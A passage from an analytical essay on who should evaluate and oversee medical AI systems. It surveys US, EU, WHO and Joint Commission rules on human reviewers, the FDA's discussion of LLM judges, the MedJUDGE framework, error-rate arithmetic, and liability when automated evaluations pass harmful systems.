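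A third group bases its argument on responsibility. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, says physicians "have to be in the loop" because medicine is more than running tests. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) reports that the physicians Parsons and Rodman want clinicians to remain accountable for treatment however accurate AI becomes. Their argument could hold even if the essay is right about accuracy, but it does not show that patients would do better.

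### Who measures whether the AI is better

The essay addresses who should decide on a patient's care, but it doesn't settle who should measure whether the AI is superior, and its own evidence depends partly on physicians' ratings of AMIE. A physician who audits a random sample of decisions after they have been issued changes nobody's treatment, so the audit avoids the losses from overruling a better system. A hospital could let AI act alone on some tasks and still have physicians audit it.

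However, an auditor's mistakes can distort the measurement. The physician in the last example would mark 108 of the 10,000 answers as wrong when only eight of those were, so a system that was right 99.9% of the time would appear to be right only 98.9% of the time. As the AI improves, the auditor's mistakes make up a larger share of its apparent errors. A second panel could re-examine just those 108 cases without knowing which answer came from the AI, using test results or the patient's later course where they exist.

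The audit also needs physicians who can still do the task. The *JAMA* article cites evidence that endoscopists' skills declined after they worked with AI, and it predicts that other skills will erode too. A hospital that stops its physicians from practising diagnosis may, years later, have few people who can tell whether an update has made the AI worse.

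## What laws, regulators and proposed standards require of human reviewers

A law or regulator may require a hospital to involve physicians even where an LLM judge would do the work well. Some rules cover the supervision of patients' care, and others cover who tests the system and who decides whether the results are good enough. Most rules deal with supervision, and none of the main ones allows only physicians to grade test answers.

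The table covers the United States, the European Union (EU), the WHO and the Joint Commission. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, wrote its guidance with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | People's role while the system is in use | People's role in producing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US law on decision-support software | In force since 2016 | A clinician must be able to check the basis of each recommendation | None for software that qualifies |
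| US regulator's discussion paper on generative AI | Not binding | Clinicians might read samples of output | Independent experts, possibly LLMs, would judge test answers |
| EU AI Act | Applies to most AI medical devices from August 2028 | A competent person must be able to overrule or stop the system | Developers must test; no rule on who grades |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Applies since 2021 | Depends on the device's instructions | Qualified people assess the clinical data |
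| WHO guidance | Advice | Clinicians watch for over-reliance | Independent audits after release |
| Joint Commission guidance | Voluntary | Trained staff report problems | Hospitals test and monitor locally |

### Software that American device law leaves out

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software from this regulation. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the exemption doesn't cover software that analyzes medical images, so systems that read scans remain devices. Exempt software must also enable health professionals to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the recommendation, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

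A developer whose product meets the conditions doesn't have to show the FDA any evidence. In effect, the law relies on each clinician to check each recommendation instead of having a regulator check the product. The software must let clinicians review its reasoning, but they might not do so. For example, the physicians in Lahore were free to disagree with their AI but still did worse when it contained planted errors.

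In January 2026 the FDA said it would ease enforcement for some software that gives a clinician a single diagnosis or treatment (National Law Review, *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health*, 2026), but not for tools used by patients and caregivers (FDA, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, 2026). The next day, the agency withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software (Sheppard Mullin, *“Deregulation” on the Menu*, 2026). Developers of regulated software still have to show that it is safe and effective, but they have less written advice on how to do so. For exempt software, the hospital's own evaluation may be the only independent one.

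Some American rules require a qualified human reviewer. Since 2025, California has barred health insurers from using AI alone to refuse care as medically unnecessary. A licensed physician or other competent health professional must make that decision. The rule requires supervision of the AI but does not specify who should measure its error rate.

### Whether the FDA accepts grades from an LLM

The FDA has no policy yet on whether a manufacturer may use an LLM judge's grades as evidence. The agency raised the possibility in an August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it describes as neither guidance nor a statement of the evidence it expects in future applications.

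The FDA is considering an approach "inspired, at a high level, by how human clinicians are evaluated and credentialed", as quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. A manufacturer would first run a large set of tests on the finished product, covering skills such as recognizing emergencies, calculating doses and admitting uncertainty. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) adds that the manufacturer would have to specify the rubrics, expert adjudicators and passing standard in advance.

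The adjudicators would have to be independent of both the manufacturer and the developer of the underlying model. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) quotes the FDA's statement that these expectations "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM". Innolitics concludes that an LLM judge is acceptable if it is independent, qualified in the clinical field and validated against a sample that people have graded. The validation requirement is Innolitics' own reading, and the company sells LLM-judge services, so it is more accurate to say that the FDA is considering LLM judges than that it accepts them.

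This kind of independence would rule out some existing arrangements, such as the one in Nairobi, where OpenAI's models graded notes that another OpenAI model had helped clinicians write. But AI judges from different companies can still share a bias, as they did in the German hospital audit.

Innolitics suggests that physicians could label 1,000 reports instead of 10,000 and leave the rest to a judge trained on their labels. If 1% of the reports were bad, the 1,000 labeled reports would include only about ten bad ones, far too few to measure how many the judge misses.

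After these tests, the manufacturer would have to confirm the results under more realistic conditions. It could run the system on past patients' data, run it silently alongside normal care, have actors play patients, ask clinicians to judge real cases, or conduct a prospective study, which the FDA does not think every device would need. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that independent organizations might maintain the test sets or supply the adjudicators. Keeping the test questions from developers would help, because models can learn a public test. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025) cites a study in which subtle changes to a programming test lowered the scores of 51 models by an average of 39.4%.

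For questions with no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with either the consensus of a qualified panel or a median clinician. These standards could give opposite results. Physicians found treatment errors in about half of visits at Penda's clinics in Nairobi, so a device could match the median clinician there and still fall well short of what a panel would accept.

Formal policy may take months or years, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA made policy for earlier kinds of AI through individual decisions long before it published guidance. The first application that relies on an LLM's grades could therefore affect policy more than the 500-plus comments on the FDA's discussion paper.

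### What American rules require after release

Manufacturers must already report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused. These reports are necessary but can't show how often a system is wrong, because most errors harm nobody and staff may not connect an injury with the software.

A manufacturer can also ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes, including the tests that each new version must pass. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can update the device within it without a new application. These plans are optional and FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers, so *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) overstates the FDA's guidance on them when it describes the guidance as mandating ongoing evaluation.

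In the discussion paper, the FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. To monitor a product, manufacturers might repeat the original tests, look for changes in performance and have independent clinicians read samples of real output. The agency also asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of this work.

Innolitics strongly favours trading studies before release for monitoring afterwards, since the studies are expensive and test only one version. The argument has some force, but patients are exposed to any fault that only monitoring reveals, and a modest sample could easily miss a severe harm that affects one patient in 1,000. The trade would be much safer if clinicians also read a random sample of outputs that no software had flagged, and if someone had the power to withdraw the device quickly.

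According to Covington's summary of the paper, manufacturers must evaluate the finished device themselves and can't leave that to the company that supplies the underlying model. The FDA is still asking how manufacturers should find out when a supplier changes the model.

### Human oversight in the European Union

The EU's AI Act classes an AI medical device as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* notes that only a narrow group of devices that manufacturers certify themselves may fall outside this class.

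Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to make human oversight possible. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, disregard its output and stop it. Article 26 requires hospitals and other users to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Both articles concern supervision, and the Act addresses testing separately. It requires developers to test against measures and thresholds chosen in advance, but it doesn't mention LLM judges or require physicians to grade the results.

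None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives the new dates. High-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices, must comply from 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned. Stand-alone high-risk systems, including those that triage emergency patients, must comply from 2 December 2027, so the earlier date may apply to some hospital software.

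A device model that is lawfully on the market before its deadline can stay there without meeting the new duties until its design changes significantly. Some hospitals could therefore use exempt systems well after 2028. The exemption might end sooner for products built on LLMs because developers often replace the underlying LLM, though this depends largely on whether regulators treat that replacement as a significant design change.

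Device manufacturers had lobbied to be regulated under medical device law alone. Lawmakers refused, but the amending regulation lets the European Commission limit duplicate requirements where device law protects patients equally well.

The Medical Device Regulation comes closest to requiring that qualified people take part in producing evidence. It requires manufacturers to carry out a clinical evaluation, a planned assessment of clinical data on a device's safety, performance and benefits, and to keep it current after release. Notified bodies, the organizations that certify higher-risk devices for the EU market, must have staff with enough clinical expertise to challenge the manufacturer's data. EU guidance from 2016, which predates the regulation, expects the manufacturer's evaluators to have a relevant degree and five years' experience, or ten years' experience if the task doesn't need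 a degree.

These evaluators have to judge the evidence as a whole, but they don't have to grade each answer. A manufacturer could plausibly have an LLM grade 10,000 answers if a qualified evaluator could explain why the grades should be trusted and how they relate to patients' outcomes. A notified body might still reject this explanation, and grades of written answers alone would be weak evidence that patients benefit.

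### The WHO and the Joint Commission

WHO guidance is not binding, but it recommends more clinician involvement in evaluation than most laws require. Its 2021 guidance on AI for health proposes a "human warranty", under which patients and clinicians evaluate a technology during development and use. Its 2024 guidance on large multimodal models recommends that independent third parties audit systems after large-scale release and publish the results, broken down by user group. Neither specifies how many outputs a physician should read.

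In September 2025, the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI advised hospitals to set up a governance group with clinical members, test AI tools in the local setting, monitor the riskier ones more closely, train staff and report safety problems confidentially. Their guidance covers evidence as well as supervision, which makes it more useful to a hospital than the device rules. But a hospital could follow it with either a physician reading 500 outputs a month or an LLM judge reading all of them, and it includes no recommendation between the two.

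### The MedJUDGE proposal

Li, Akhtar and colleagues propose more specific rules for LLM judges. They started with 11,727 publications, removed most of them with a keyword filter, and included 49 in their review. It overlaps in subject with the review of 134 studies but focuses on how researchers checked their LLM judges.

Only 13 of the 49 studies tested the judge for any kind of bias. Three looked at the order of the answers, one at their length, and two at whether a judge preferred its own output. None tested whether the judge's performance was stable over time, distinguished minor errors from life-threatening ones, or accounted for the individual patient's circumstances. Thirteen studies involved no human experts, and the other 36 had a median of three. Only one judge was in routine use.

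The MedJUDGE framework has three parts, and its requirements increase with the risk to patients. Validity covers whether the judge suits the task and comes from a different model family than the system under test. Safety covers bias, accumulated errors and deliberate manipulation. Accountability covers human experts, monitoring and records.

| Requirement | Low risk: research and teaching | Moderate risk: people verify output before clinical use | High risk: output may directly affect care |
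|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | Panel at one site | Specialists from several sites | Panels at several institutions, with replication |
| Safety tests for bias | Where feasible | Missing critical tests block use | All tests, plus an outside audit |
| Maximum error rate for all judges together | 30% | 10% | 5% |
| Monitoring | Fixed version and dated records | Recalibration every quarter | Continuous, with known test cases |
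| Documents | Description of the model | Full validation file | Audit trail and contact with the FDA |

At every level, the judge must also give nearly the same score when the order of answers or the scoring scale changes, and its scores must have little correlation with answer length. These tests are sensible and easy to run, but a judge that gave every answer a 5, as the Rwandan judges nearly did when they graded demographic bias, would pass them all. The framework's tests with known errors and its comparisons with experts are therefore much more important.

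Suppose three judges check a discharge summary one after another, each for a different quality, and each is wrong 15% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.85³, or 39%. By the formula in Li, Akhtar and colleagues' section on accumulated errors, a correlation of 0.6 would lower that chance to about 19%, because the errors would fall on the same summaries more often. This contradicts their statement that correlated errors would make the problem worse.

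Correlated errors do make a majority vote among three judges less reliable. If judges with that error rate were independent, the majority would be wrong in 6.1% of cases (Li, Akhtar and colleagues give 5.7%, apparently leaving out the cases where all three are wrong). With a correlation of 0.6, the majority would be wrong in 11.4% of cases, which is too high for even moderate-risk use under the framework.

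The researchers acknowledge that their thresholds need testing. They took the 30% limit from the rate at which physicians disagree in HealthBench, then chose stricter limits for riskier uses. A single error rate also counts a missed drug allergy the same as a false alarm about style. Hospitals could adopt the framework's records, version controls and expert panels now, but they have no good reason to treat 5% as safe.

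Other researchers want a narrower role for LLM judges. In a review with particular attention to plastic surgery, Genovese, Hegstrom and Prabha say the role should be "supportive rather than substitutive", though they see value in using them for efficient, standardized evaluation under controlled conditions.

### Someone has to decide how much harm is acceptable

The best argument for keeping a person in charge is that someone has to decide how to weigh different kinds of error, even if machines grade as well as physicians. Suppose two chatbots each advise 1,000 callers. Chatbot A sends 50 people to hospital needlessly and misses two emergencies, while chatbot B sends 10 people needlessly and misses six. An automated judge that agreed perfectly with physicians would count these errors correctly, but A is the better choice only if missing one emergency is worse than sending ten people to hospital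 needlessly.

Someone has to choose that exchange rate, explain it to patients and staff, and take responsibility for the consequences, because no kappa or correlation can supply it. According to Innolitics, the FDA would count needless escalation as a harm too, so the agency has the same problem in setting a passing standard.

This argument supports having an accountable person, but it doesn't show that the person must be a physician. Patients bear the risk and may have different priorities, and a hospital's board controls the money and staff needed to reduce that risk. Physicians are needed to explain how a missed emergency is likely to harm someone, but they have no special authority over how much a community should pay to avoid one.

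A signature can also create the appearance of control where none exists, which is a serious objection to requiring one. Reading 10,000 graded answers at ten minutes each would take a physician almost 1,700 hours, so a physician who signs off on the whole set is mostly trusting the judge. In a 2022 article, the technology policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Green concluded that people are largely unable to do the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies help to legitimize faulty systems. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", who takes the blame for a system that he or she barely controls.

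The objection holds for signatures on results that nobody could check, but it is much weaker when the signer claims only what the evidence supports. A physician who read a random 300 of the 10,000 answers and found none dangerous could reasonably vouch that fewer than about one in 100 of all the answers were dangerous, but not that the system was safe.

The physician who signs off also needs the authority to refuse. If the launch date is fixed and the physician can only approve, the signature gives the hospital someone to blame without benefiting patients. The AI Act addresses part of this problem by requiring competence, training and authority, but it sets no minimum sample size or review time.

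### Who is liable when an automated evaluation passes a harmful system

No reported court decision appears to settle this question, and none of the 49 studies in the MedJUDGE review addressed liability. General law gives some indication of what courts might do.

In the United States, an injured patient would probably sue the physician and the hospital first. Following an AI system's advice does not excuse a physician whose care falls below the professional standard. A hospital may be liable if it chose or supervised the system carelessly, and its evaluation records could become evidence. If those records showed that the hospital's LLM judge missed one serious error in ten and that no physician read the outputs the judge approved, the hospital would find it hard to defend its process as reasonable.

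The patient could also sue the manufacturer, although FDA review sometimes blocks such claims. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that the FDA's strictest form of approval blocks most claims under state law, but in 1996 it had let claims proceed over a device cleared by an easier route, which most AI devices use. If a separate company supplied the LLM judge, it might owe the manufacturer compensation under their contract. Suing that company would be harder for the patient, who would have to show that it owed patients a duty of care.

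A new EU directive on product liability will give patients stronger rights against manufacturers. It expressly covers software, including AI, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Patients will have to show that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A passing grade from an LLM judge would not be a sufficient defence. The European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue over carelessness in the use of AI.

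The closest precedent for suing an evaluator is a case about breast implants. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled its implants with industrial silicone, while the German notified body TÜV Rheinland certified the company's quality system. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body has no general duty to test devices or make surprise inspections, but must act when there is evidence that a device may not meet the rules. The court left the conditions for liability to national law, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent. LLM judges are not notified bodies, and the facts were very different, but a company would be in a similarly weak legal position if its automated check flagged dangerous answers and nobody read the flags.
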